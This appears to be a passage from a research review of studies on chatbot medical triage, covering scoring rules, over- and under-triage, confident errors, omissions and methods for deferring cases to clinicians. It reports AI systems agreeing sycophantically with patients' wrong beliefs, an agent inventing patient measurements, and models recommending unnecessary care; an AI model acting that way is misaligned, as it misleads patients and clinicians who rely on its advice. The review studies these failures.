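In a May 2026 follow-up, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues reconstructed all 60 original vignettes and tested three small open models, with mixed results. With everyday wording, Gemma 3 4B was 16.7 percentage points more accurate when it answered freely than when it chose a letter, but the larger Gemma 3 12B was 10 points less accurate. Qwen3-8B was also less accurate, by 6.7 points, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

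Part of the reversal arose because the larger Gemma model sometimes gave conditional advice, such as going to hospital if blood pressure was above a certain level and to a clinic if it was lower. That may be sensible when the reading is missing, but the judges had to turn it into a single letter. Most of the other differences between formats were between neighbouring levels of urgency.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a case was an emergency. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.95 and 1.00 while the model was processing the description, whichever format the answer would take. The classifier did worse just before the model chose a letter. So the models seem to have registered the urgency but partly failed to use it in their answers. This fits the asthma answer in which ChatGPT Health identified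 a danger sign and then gave reassuring advice, but nobody has examined that product's internal activity in the same way.

These three models are far smaller than the ones behind consumer chatbots, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But because the effect changed direction, testers can't correct an exam-style score by adding a fixed number of points, and have to use the form of answer that patients will get.

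### Strict and lenient scoring

Scores also depend on what counts as a miss. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Anthonio and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three models on 200 invented cases of fever, based on patterns in 1,200 visits to Nigerian primary health centres. The models chose whether to treat each patient at the centre, refer them the same day or refer them immediately. Lenient scoring counted an emergency as handled safely if the model chose either kind of referral, while strict scoring required an immediate one.

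| Model | Emergencies handled safely, lenient | Emergencies handled safely, strict | Mild cases kept at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 23% | 95% |

Llama 3.1 8B looked perfectly safe under one rule and very dangerous under the other. The strict score can also mislead, because it ignores over-triage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% but sent 85% of the patients who needed a same-day referral as immediate emergencies. A health centre would also need the last column to know whether its local hospital could cope. The authors work for Iyawo Health, which sells a triage product, but they have published their data and code.

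ChatGPT Health's score also depends on which rule is used. In all 33 emergencies it missed, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, so it would have scored 100% under the lenient rule and 48% under the strict one. The strict rule is right here because someone with worsening asthma could die in that time.

Matching the exact urgency level matters less when neighbouring levels lead to the same action. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) ran an LLM triage tool on 10,030 American emergency department records and compared its ratings with the recorded levels on a five-point scale. The tool matched 57.5% of them, under-triaged 13.1% and over-triaged 29.5%. It placed 67% of the most critical patients at a less urgent level, but almost always by only one level. The difference between the top two levels can decide who gets treated first in a crowded emergency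 department, but for someone at home, both mean going to hospital immediately.

### Too much care or too little

Chatbots can recommend unnecessary care as well as miss emergencies. In a benchmark that Gourabathina and colleagues published in September 2026, doctors and five older models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the doctors' majority view 91.7% of the time, and individual doctors did so 90.5% of the time. Most of the models, however, recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and rewriting the patient's message often made this worse. The rewriting affected most models' accuracy much more than the doctors'.

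The benchmark doesn't measure how well the models separate an emergency from a routine visit, because it counts both as needing to be seen. A model that told a heart attack patient to visit a clinic next week would be marked correct on whether the patient needed a visit.

Both kinds of error fit a tendency to give answers in the middle of the urgency scale. ChatGPT Health did best on people who needed a doctor at some point and worst on people who needed either nothing or an ambulance. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues found the same clustering in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), where they gave six LLMs a nurse-patient conversation in stages. The models picked out relevant facts from the later stages but gave the correct urgency level a lower probability as the conversation went on. They also agreed with each other more than with the right answers, so asking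 a second chatbot would be a poor check on the first.

One of the peer reviewers suggested that the extremes are rare in training data. Another possible, simpler explanation is that advice to see a doctor soon sounds responsible in almost any case, so a model trained on people's approval may rarely be penalized for giving it. Nobody has shown which explanation is right.

Written rules might correct the drift, but the results conflict. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, built a system in which an LLM works through telephone nurses' guidelines question by question. It was 95% accurate, compared with 47% for an LLM that judged the cases itself, and it almost eliminated over-triage. The authors work for Vstorm, which developed the system. Heerschap and colleagues found that a version of their tool with added rules under-triaged 29.8% of patients, more than twice as many as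 the version without them. The results may depend on whether the rules replace the model's judgement or only add to it, but the studies also used different patients and scales.

### Newer models

Models have improved since these disputes began. In the urology test by Cai and colleagues, from August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models recommended hospital care for every emergency. However, they were given complete written cases. The results for *CARE-Bench*, published the same month, are less reassuring. In that test, the model receives each patient's story in up to three stages and can answer freely. Urgent cases include those needing same-day care.

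| Model | Urgent cases missed | Urgent cases missed, with a short safety instruction | Other cases wrongly called urgent | Wrongly called urgent, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 9.8% | 18.3% | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 13.7% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 37.3% | 2.8% | 6.0% |

The instruction told the model only to be brief, safe and focused on what to do. It reduced missed urgent cases for those three models, but not for every model tested. With the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best overall score but missed 23.5% of urgent cases, up from 15.7% without it. When models missed an urgent case, they usually still recommended seeing a clinician but didn't make clear that the visit couldn't wait.

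The test included only 51 urgent messages, so a difference of two or three cases between models means little. It also cut answers off after roughly 225 words, which could have made a long-winded model look worse than it is. An LLM, GPT-5.5, classified all the answers, including its own. Two human reviewers who checked a sample agreed with it on whether an answer was urgent in 99% and 95% of cases, so the classification probably isn't a major source of error.

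With the instruction, the models averaged 58% accuracy across all stages and 74% when they had the patient's whole story. This helps explain why models do well on complete cases but poorly in conversation, where they may give bad advice before they have all the facts.

### From advice to action

None of these tests measured what sick people did after reading the advice. The Oxford trial came closest, but its participants only said what they would do in an imagined illness. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) involved real users of Google's health app and invited 5,960 adults to take part. Participants who used a chatbot designed to prepare them for an appointment more often felt ready for it than those who used a basic chatbot. But the researchers asked them right after the chat, and helping someone prepare for a visit is much safer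 than helping them decide whether to have one. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji calls real-world triage the "litmus test" for these products and thinks human clinicians are still better at it.

A simple calculation shows why a better model may not be enough. Suppose that a person with an emergency gets to hospital in time only if they report the important facts, the chatbot recognises the emergency, and they follow its advice. Then

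chance of getting there in time = chance of reporting the facts × chance of correct advice × chance of following it

If these chances are 80%, 95% and 80%, about 61% of people get there in time. A chatbot that never made a mistake would raise this only to 64%, while people following correct advice 95% of the time would raise it to 72%. These percentages are invented, but the Oxford trial found large losses at the first and last steps, which most tests don't measure. A better chatbot could help with both by asking for missing facts and giving one clear instruction.

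The studies together give fairly firm evidence that leading models recognise most textbook emergencies when someone describes them fully. The models are less reliable when an illness is still getting worse or the description is incomplete. Their mistakes are usually one level of urgency away from the right answer, and an error of that size can be harmless or fatal, depending on the level. No single percentage describes how often chatbots miss emergencies, because the rate changes with the model, the cases, the form of the answer and the definition of a miss. The Oxford trial shows that an accurate model doesn't necessarily help its users, although nobody has repeated the trial in the same form with current models.

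The studies can't show whether chatbots cause more or fewer people to reach hospital in time. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people with new symptoms to use a chatbot or their usual sources, then checking their medical records. The trial would have to be very large, because few users have an emergency. Suppose 1% of users do, and the chatbot raises the share of them who get help in time from 60% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, researchers would need about 360 emergencies in each group, or roughly 70,000 people in all. That would be a huge trial for a university, but 70,000 is a tiny fraction of the number of people who ask ChatGPT a health question each week.

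## How confident wrong suggestions arise and what harm they do

Wrong advice does less damage when it sounds unsure, because the reader has a reason to check it. Chatbots often don't sound unsure when they are wrong. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, its stated confidence was almost as high for wrong answers as for right ones. Experiments have identified several causes of confident errors, and a single error can have more than one.

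### Building on a false detail

Patients misremember test results, and medical records contain mistakes. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle such errors. They wrote 300 medical queries, each containing one invented detail, such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin" or a "cardiac spiral sign". HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* reports that six chatbots accepted the invented detail and elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of cases. A doctor who had never heard of a test would probably look it up or ask where the result came from.

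Those models are now old, but the weakness also appeared in MedMisBench, a 2026 test with 10,932 questions. Sivanathan and colleagues report that adding a plausible falsehood lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. Models were most easily misled by falsehoods in authoritative clinical language. An error copied from a medical record could therefore do more damage than a patient's own guess.

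A system can also invent the false detail itself. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* tested OpenManus, an AI agent that works through a case in steps, on simulated consultations. OpenManus made up patient statements or measurements in 97% of the scenarios. A filter caught most of these inventions, but the rest affected the diagnosis in 70% of scenarios. Once an invented blood pressure is in the agent's notes, later steps may treat it as a real reading.

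### Agreeing with the patient's explanation

Patients often suggest a cause for their symptoms, and a chatbot that accepts it may not fully consider others. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) describes an example that clinicians checked. A patient reported occasional chest tightness, poor sleep and restless legs, and asked if "this is really anxiety". The patient also took metoprolol for palpitations and ischaemic heart disease, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood. The model replied that the symptoms were "very consistent with anxiety". It then mentioned the heart disease and advised emergency care for warning signs such as new or severe chest pain.

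The clinicians judged this a mistake because the model put anxiety first and delayed urgent safety advice for someone with known heart disease. They described the tightness as new, although the patient said only that it happened "sometimes". The reply could have included questions about when the tightness started and whether exercise brought it on. Instead, the patient had to work out whether it was one of the warning signs.

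The example comes from MedMistake, a collection of errors that Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*. One LLM played the doctor and another the patient, and two LLM judges looked for mistakes. The researchers turned the mistakes into short questions and kept 3,390 that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong. Medical experts reviewed 299 of these and confirmed 211 distinct mistakes.

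Twelve models then answered the confirmed questions. GPT-5.2 did best, with 53% correct, and Mistral Large did worst, with 13%. On the nine questions about urgency, no model got more than three right and six models got none. The results show that models from different companies often fail on the same questions. They can't be used to estimate how often models make such mistakes in general, because the researchers deliberately kept questions that strong models had failed.

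Training a model to sound friendly can make it more likely to agree with a user who is wrong, which is called *sycophancy*. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

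The warm models' error rate on medical exam questions was 8.6 percentage points higher than the original models'. Across four tests, only one of them medical, the gap was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief and about 7 points when the user didn't. It was about 12 points when the user expressed sadness. Warm models may therefore be especially likely to agree with frightened patients who say "it's probably just stress", even when that belief should be challenged.

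As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so further training alone doesn't explain the errors. Four of the five warm models kept their scores on a test of general knowledge, so a developer could make a chatbot less safe without noticing the change in standard tests.

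The paper's abstract gives increases in errors of 10 to 30 points, but the average increases on the four tests range from 4.9 to 8.6 points. The models are old, and companies may use better methods to make their products friendly. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a smaller and less consistent effect. But the problem has occurred in a real product. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable.

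### Misjudging new facts

A doctor who suspects migraine should reconsider if the patient then mentions a stiff neck, but not if the patient mentions being left-handed. McCoy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell how much a new fact matters. They presented a case and a possible diagnosis, added one fact, and asked how much it changed the likelihood of the diagnosis. Sivanathan and colleagues report that leading models did worse than experienced physicians and were overconfident. The models also rarely answered that the new fact made no difference.

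A model that treats irrelevant facts as evidence can become more confident in a diagnosis without any useful new information. This is not quite the same as clinging to a first answer. Suppose the model starts with a 20% probability of migraine, and four irrelevant details each lead it to multiply the odds by 1.5. The probability rises to 56%, although it should still be 20%.

Sivanathan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues in which LLMs favoured an answer once they had committed to it, but changed it too readily when challenged. A chatbot that had settled on migraine might explain away the patient's stiff neck. One that had correctly advised going to hospital might back down when the patient objected.

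### Leaving out a needed action

A reply can be dangerous even if every statement in it is true. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents the NOHARM benchmark, which measures this by comparing a model's recommendations with what specialists think the patient needs. A 2026 update added newer models, including GPT-5.5.

The researchers began with 4,356 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent electronically to specialists in 2023 and 2024. They picked 149 candidate cases and changed details so nobody could identify the patients. Specialists approved 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, often after adding missing information or adjusting the recommendations. For each case, they also chose ten changes that shouldn't affect the right advice, which produced another 1,000 versions.

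To build the marking scheme, the researchers had eight LLMs propose both good and bad actions for each case, then merged 17,278 proposals into 4,249. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 to 9:

| Rating | Meaning | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | The doctor should do it | Leaving it out (*omission*) |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Neither |
| 1 to 3 | The doctor should not do it | Recommending it (*commission*) |

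A rating of 1 or 9, the ends of the scale, meant that an error could cause severe harm. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way. An LLM matched each answer to the list of actions and agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a reaction five days after a dose of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. She turned blue and her blood pressure became unstable. She had since recovered and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, made an error of commission by suggesting that she receive the drug again more slowly, with medicines to prevent another reaction.

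Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors across the 20 LLMs and four specialised clinical tools in the main analysis. Depending on the system, following its advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools, which search medical sources before answering, had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice.

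Wu and colleagues warn that these figures are not rates of harm in real care. The test assumes that a doctor follows the answer as if it were complete, and the grader often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it. Many omissions involved counselling or follow-up. Doctors wrote the cases, which were puzzling but mostly not urgent, so the results may not apply to a patient describing a new symptom at home.

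The large share of omissions also depends partly on the method. If the marking scheme lists many desirable actions, a short answer will leave some out. But this can't explain the severe errors, because three physicians had to agree that leaving out the action could cause severe harm.

Other tests with long marking schemes have produced similar results. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points lost. The summaries referred people with the right urgency in 94.9% of 413 emergency questions. However, physicians had listed specific false or harmful claims to avoid for 2,065 questions, and the summaries made at least one of these claims in 22.2% of those questions. Some of these summaries had passed a general check for factual errors.

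### How the models compared with doctors

Doctors also leave things out of their plans. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), primary care physicians working without AI wrote plans that followed guidelines in 50.5% of 200 scenarios. They lost marks mainly for leaving out tests, treatments, safety checks or urgent steps, often in hospital and specialist cases outside their usual work. Only 2% of their plans departed from the guidelines in a major way. After the physicians saw an AI's advice, 70.0% of their plans followed the guidelines.

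Wu and colleagues also compared models with doctors on the 100 original NOHARM cases. They recruited 101 American generalist physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases. For two cases the physicians could use ordinary references but no AI, for two they had GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. The score combined *precision*, the share of recommended actions that the experts approved, with *recall*, the share of approved actions that the plan included:

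score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

More serious errors carried more weight. A plan with 90% precision and 50% recall would score 64%, so advice that is mostly correct still scores poorly if it omits half of what the patient needs.

Physicians scored higher with access to AI than without it, but still below the leading models working alone. This is good evidence that current models can write fuller plans than generalists for specialist questions. It is weaker evidence that the models are safer, because the trial's main measure was the combined score, not the rate of severe errors. The physicians also knew that no patient depended on their answers and may have left routine steps unstated.

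### False reassurance and false alarm

One way these errors can harm patients is through false reassurance, which delays care. The patient with chest tightness, for example, would get treatment later if they accepted anxiety as the cause when they were developing a heart attack.

Users also have trouble judging from experience whether to trust reassurance. In the earlier symptom checker example, reassurance was wrong for only about 1 in 1,800 people. A person could receive correct reassurance for years and reasonably come to trust it, then receive the same reassurance in an emergency, when it is wrong.

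A false alarm sends a healthy person for tests or treatment. Most people lose only time and money and have some worry, but a scan can reveal a harmless abnormality that leads to an operation, and drugs can cause serious reactions. Suppose half of the people with false alarms go for tests, and 1 in 500 of those suffers a serious complication. Suppose also that an alarm saves the life of 1 in 10 people who really have the disease. With 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the results for 100,000 users would be:

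| Share of users with the disease | Lives saved | Serious complications from false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 10 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a warning worth giving for a fairly common emergency can do more harm than good for a very rare one.

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, found that OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians, tended to be cautious in triage. Benchmarks may make such caution look better than it is. In the NOHARM benchmark, physicians rated only medical harm to the patient, so the ratings left out crowded emergency departments and medical bills. Tests with simulated patients also leave out the worry a false alarm causes.

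### Confirmed harm and potential harm

Nearly all the figures above describe harm that could happen. Some researchers grade the severity of that harm without considering how likely it is. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), a study of chatbots that give in to caregivers, the grading instructions are to rate severity "if the consequence occurs, not its likelihood". This helps identify dangerous advice, but a "severe" grade doesn't mean anyone was hurt or even that injury was likely.

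Potentially harmful advice can be much more common than confirmed injury. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of an LLM that advised clinicians at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Its advice was potentially harmful in 7.8% of consultations, most often because it recommended an unsuitable medicine or left out an important diagnosis. Follow-up found no confirmed injury from this advice, even though clinicians often acted on it. Some patients may have been lucky or recovered anyway, and follow-up can miss harm that appears later or at another hospital.

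Doctors have published a few cases in which a patient came to harm or faced a dangerous delay. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who relied on the chatbot's mistaken assessment and sought care late. A transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood flow to part of the brain, can be followed by a full stroke. The confirmed harm from this false reassurance was the delay and the risk that came with it.

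*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a clearer injury. A 60-year-old man who wanted to avoid chloride consulted ChatGPT and then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and needed hospital treatment. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they couldn't establish exactly what ChatGPT had told him. He was also asking about diet rather than a symptom.

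Individual cases show that harm is possible but not how common it is. A hospital treating someone for a stroke that was diagnosed late may never learn that the patient asked a chatbot first, and the company that has a record of the conversation usually doesn't know what happened afterwards. The small number of published cases is therefore weak evidence that harm is rare. For the same reason, nobody can count how many people got to hospital in time because a chatbot warned them.

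### What reduces the errors

Researchers have had the most success in reducing false statements. Omar and colleagues added an instruction warning the models that the information might be wrong. The agent study tested versions of OpenManus adapted for medicine, including one with extra tools. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a model received relevant drug information when checking 213 prescriptions.

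| Countermeasure | Error | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | Elaborating on an invented detail | 66% of answers | 44% |
| Medical version of the agent, with tools | Invented facts affecting the diagnosis | 70% of scenarios | 36% |
| Supplying drug information | False claims in a prescription review | 20% of prescriptions | 5% |

The warning helped GPT-4o most, cutting its rate from 53% to 23%. Making the models' output less random had no clear effect. Supplying drug information worked best, but looking up a dose is easier than working out why someone is dizzy, so the gain may not carry over to diagnosis. Even with that information, most of the remaining errors involved drug interactions, often in complex prescriptions.

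Omissions are harder to fix. Wu and colleagues found that asking for complete advice improved general-purpose models but made the specialised clinical tools worse, perhaps because those tools already had detailed instructions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI checkers on clinical notes with one fact deliberately removed, and the best versions found only 25% to 37% of the omissions. A checker can compare a false statement with the record, but to find an omission it must infer what should have been there.

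Having a second model review an answer can help. In NOHARM, review by a different model raised the score by 2.6 percentage points more than having the same model review its own work. The gains depended on a strong model doing the final review, and some combinations did no better than the best single model.

Self-review also has a more basic weakness, since a model that misunderstands a problem may misunderstand it again when checking its answer. Mancoridis and Hitzig measured how consistently ten models applied a concept when writing an answer and when judging it. The more consistent models tended to repeat more of the MedMistake errors, even after allowing for medical exam scores. This doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, because the study covered only ten models and the result weakened considerably when the researchers left out one of their 12 consistency tests. But it is a good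 reason not to treat a model's agreement with itself as proof that its advice is safe.

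## Whether a system can tell when to hand a case over

A model that can't reliably correct its own mistakes might still recognise the cases where a mistake is likely and pass them to a clinician. Engineers call this *deferral*. How readily a system should defer depends on the consequences of its two possible errors, which are failing to refer a patient who needed a clinician and referring one who didn't.

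### The cost of each error

The earlier rule for sending a patient for urgent assessment works here too. If *p* is the chance of a dangerous condition, keeping the case costs *p* × C_miss on average, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. Handing it over costs (1 − *p*) × C_over, where C_over is the cost of a needless referral. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

*p* > C_over ÷ (C_over + C_miss)

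If a miss is 200 times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold for handing a case over is a risk of 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%. Among 1,000 patients who each have a 0.5% chance of a brain bleed, handing over none would miss 5 bleeds, which is as bad as 1,000 needless referrals. Handing over all of them would cause 995 needless referrals, so the two choices are almost equally bad.

The threshold is far below the 40% or 50% at which a bleed might become the most likely diagnosis. Most of the methods below measure how sure a model is of its leading diagnosis, but the rule uses a different quantity.

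The ratio of 200 is a value judgement. Sivanathan and colleagues say only that missing a brain bleed is orders of magnitude worse than an unnecessary scan. A ratio of 50 would give a threshold of about 2%, and a ratio of 1,000 would give 0.1%. The rule also assumes that the clinician will find the condition. If clinicians find it in only 80% of patients who have it, handing over achieves less, so the threshold rises from 0.5% to about 0.6%.

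A system can often ask another question before it decides. In the earlier headache example, 1% of patients had a bleed, so a system that refers anyone with a risk above 0.5% would refer everyone. If it first asks whether the pain peaked within seconds, only 11% say yes, and the risk for those who say no is about 1 in 1,800, so this one question cuts referrals by almost 90%. Choosing questions is harder when no single answer would settle the case. Sivanathan and colleagues point out that a system that always asks the most informative next question can do worse than one that plans several questions together.

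### When there are too few clinicians

The rule treats each patient separately, as if a clinician were always free. Suppose 1,000 people use a service each day and its clinicians can see only 100 of them:

| Chance of a dangerous condition | Patients | Expected to have it | With enough clinicians | With 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2.0 | Hand over | Hand over |
| 2% | 80 | 1.6 | Hand over | Hand over |
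| 1% | 200 | 2.0 | Hand over | Keep |
| 0.1% | 700 | 0.7 | Keep | Keep |

With enough clinicians, the service would hand over 300 people, including 5.6 of the 6.3 who are dangerously ill on an average day. With 100 places it does best to take the patients at highest risk, and it reaches 3.6. In effect the threshold has risen to somewhere between 1% and 2%. If λ is the value of a clinician's time to the next patient in the queue, the rule becomes

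*p* > (C_over + λ) ÷ (C_over + C_miss)

When λ is twice the cost of a needless referral, for example, the threshold is 3 ÷ 201, or 1.5%.

Managers can calculate the harm the shortage causes. Not referring the 200 people at 1% risk avoids 198 needless referrals but misses two dangerous illnesses, which count as much as 400 needless referrals. The service should pay for the 200 extra appointments if they cost less than the difference, which is equivalent to 202 needless referrals. Until it does, those people's risk is unchanged, so the system should tell them to seek care elsewhere and not reassure them just because its own clinicians are full.

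Developers often set the threshold by choosing what share of cases to hand over, such as the least certain 5% or 50%. This fixes clinicians' workload in advance, but it also fixes how many emergencies the system will not hand over, and usually no one states that number.

### Confidence cut-offs

The simplest method is to give each answer a confidence score and hand over every case below a cut-off. Saenz and colleagues studied this in telemedicine in *From Concept to Clinic*, posted on medRxiv in March 2026. An AI system for primary care and clinicians diagnosed the same patients, and the clinicians did not see the system's answer. According to a summary by Sivanathan and colleagues, the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of cases above a cut-off the researchers had set beforehand, and in 87.0% of cases below it. The summary gives the 96.3% as a share of 1,094 encounters,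 but it is unclear whether those include the cases below the cut-off.

The cut-off held back 82.1% of the AI diagnoses that bore no relation to the true one. The other 17.9% were above it, and a system working alone would have given those diagnoses to patients. The clinician agreed with the system in most of the cases below the cut-off.

The bigger limitation is that the study included only encounters that involved a single problem and had a diagnosis definite enough for routine care. It left out people with several unrelated concerns and those for whom many diagnoses remained possible. These are the patients a system most needs to hand over, so the result provides little evidence about whether it would. Agreement between the clinician and the system is also weaker evidence than a confirmed diagnosis, because both may have missed the same illness.

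In an earlier comparison with doctors, the system developed by the Israeli start-up K Health gave recommendations only when it was highly confident, which was about 80% of the time, according to Medical Economics (2025). Its good results have a similar gap, since they leave out the roughly 20% of cases where it was least sure.

In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a confidence cut-off on harder cases, using the records of 546 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital. Their system, Decision2Care, chooses which examinations and tests to look up and gives a probability for every option at each step. It kept a case if its confidence in the final diagnosis was at least 70%.

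| Cases | Number | Diagnosed correctly | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 269 | 98.5% | 4 |
| Handed over | 277 | 76% | 67 |

Almost half of the kept cases (130) were appendicitis, and the system got all of those right. The four errors all involved the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas. In each, a single imaging report had raised the system's confidence from below 50% to above 70%. One patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, but the system had never ordered the blood test for pancreatitis. When the researchers added the test result, the system kept its wrong diagnosis, but its confidence dropped below the cut-off.

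Bao and colleagues also checked whether confidence fell when the evidence got worse. Without the patient's history, the system kept 35% of cases instead of 50%, and 97.5% of those were still correct. When the researchers replaced the decisive test results with normal ones, it kept only 4%. A confidence score should fall like this, although about one in six cases in that 4% was wrong. The study covered 12 diseases at one hospital, and every patient had one of them. The system could also consult scans and blood tests, which a chatbot talking to someone at home can't do.

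### Calibration

A cut-off of 70%, or 0.5%, works as intended only if the probabilities are accurate. A model has good *calibration* if, of the patients it gives a 20% chance of pneumonia, about 20% have it. Developers can't assume that the probabilities inside an LLM are calibrated in this way, because they describe how likely the next word is. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, warn that this is not the same as the probability of disease. A model might, for example, divide its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which are the same illness.

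Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting predictions into ten groups (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and comparing the average prediction in each group with the share of patients who had the condition. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (patients in group ÷ all patients) × |average prediction − actual share|

A calibration error of zero is a perfect score, but it can hide serious errors about rare conditions. Suppose a model gives 500 people a 0.2% risk when it is really 1%, and another 500 a 1% risk when it is really 0.2%. All 1,000 fall in the group with the lowest predicted risks, where the average prediction and the actual share are both 0.6%, so the error is zero. If the model hands over cases above a 0.5% threshold, it will get every one of these decisions wrong, keeping the 500 people whose real risk is 1% and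 handing over the rest.

Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, identified a related problem with LLMs that read reports of spinal scans. About 95% of the correct answers were "no", so the largest group dominated the score. Their best-calibrated version, which took its probability from the model's internal activity, had an error of 0.01 on the usual measure but 0.08 on a measure that gave more weight to the smaller groups. When the same model stated a probability in words, the error was 0.27, which is a good reason not to rely on a chatbot that says it is "90% sure".

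The adjusted measure still uses ten equal groups, so it wouldn't detect the errors in the 1,000-person example. Testers would have to check predictions near the threshold, and they would need a lot of patients. Among 200 people with a predicted risk of 0.5%, only one would be expected to be ill, which is too few to show whether the real risk was twice as high.

Developers can correct poor calibration by fitting an adjustment to patients whose diagnoses they know, but the correction may not work elsewhere. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five simple models, none of them LLMs, to detect chronic kidney disease in 400 patients from a hospital in India. On held-out patients from the same hospital, the best versions were nearly perfectly calibrated, with errors of 0.022 or less. On 97 patients from Boston, the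 errors were between 0.68 and 0.76, and the models did about as well as guessing at identifying who was ill. The test was deliberately harsh, because the disease was much rarer in Boston and 7 of the 24 inputs were missing there, so it doesn't show how much calibration would worsen in ordinary use.

If only the base rate differs, the correction is simple. Suppose developers calibrated a model in a clinic where 10% of patients had a condition, then released it to the public, of whom 1% have it. A prediction of 5% should become about 0.5%, because the starting odds are 11 times lower. But developers rarely know the new base rate exactly, and home users may describe the same illness differently from clinic patients.

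### Conformal prediction

Another method, *conformal prediction*, produces a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin lesions, sets aside about 500 cases for this purpose. With 500 cases and a target of 90%, a typical procedure is:

1. Run the model on the 500 cases, none of which it saw in training.
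2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis, so a high score means the model was badly surprised.
3. Sort the scores and take the 451st lowest, which is just over 90% of the way up. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85, or 15%.

The set will then contain the true diagnosis for at least 90% of new patients on average, however bad the model is, though a bad model will produce larger sets. A system could hand over any case whose set includes a dangerous condition or diagnoses that call for different levels of urgency.

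The guarantee is an average over all patients, so it protects only weakly against rare emergencies. If the model gives a patient with a headache a 70% chance of migraine, 20% of tension headache and 2% of a brain bleed, the set contains only the first two. If 1% of patients have a bleed, a system could leave bleeding out of every set and still be right 99% of the time. Developers can prevent this by setting a separate cut-off for each disease. However, to guarantee that the sets include 99.5% of bleeds without adding "bleed" to every set, they would need at least 199 confirmed bleeds among the cases they set aside.

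Large sets cause the opposite problem. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the opinions of several experts on the same cell samples. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones. In triage, if most sets included an unlikely but dangerous diagnosis, the system would send most patients to a clinician.

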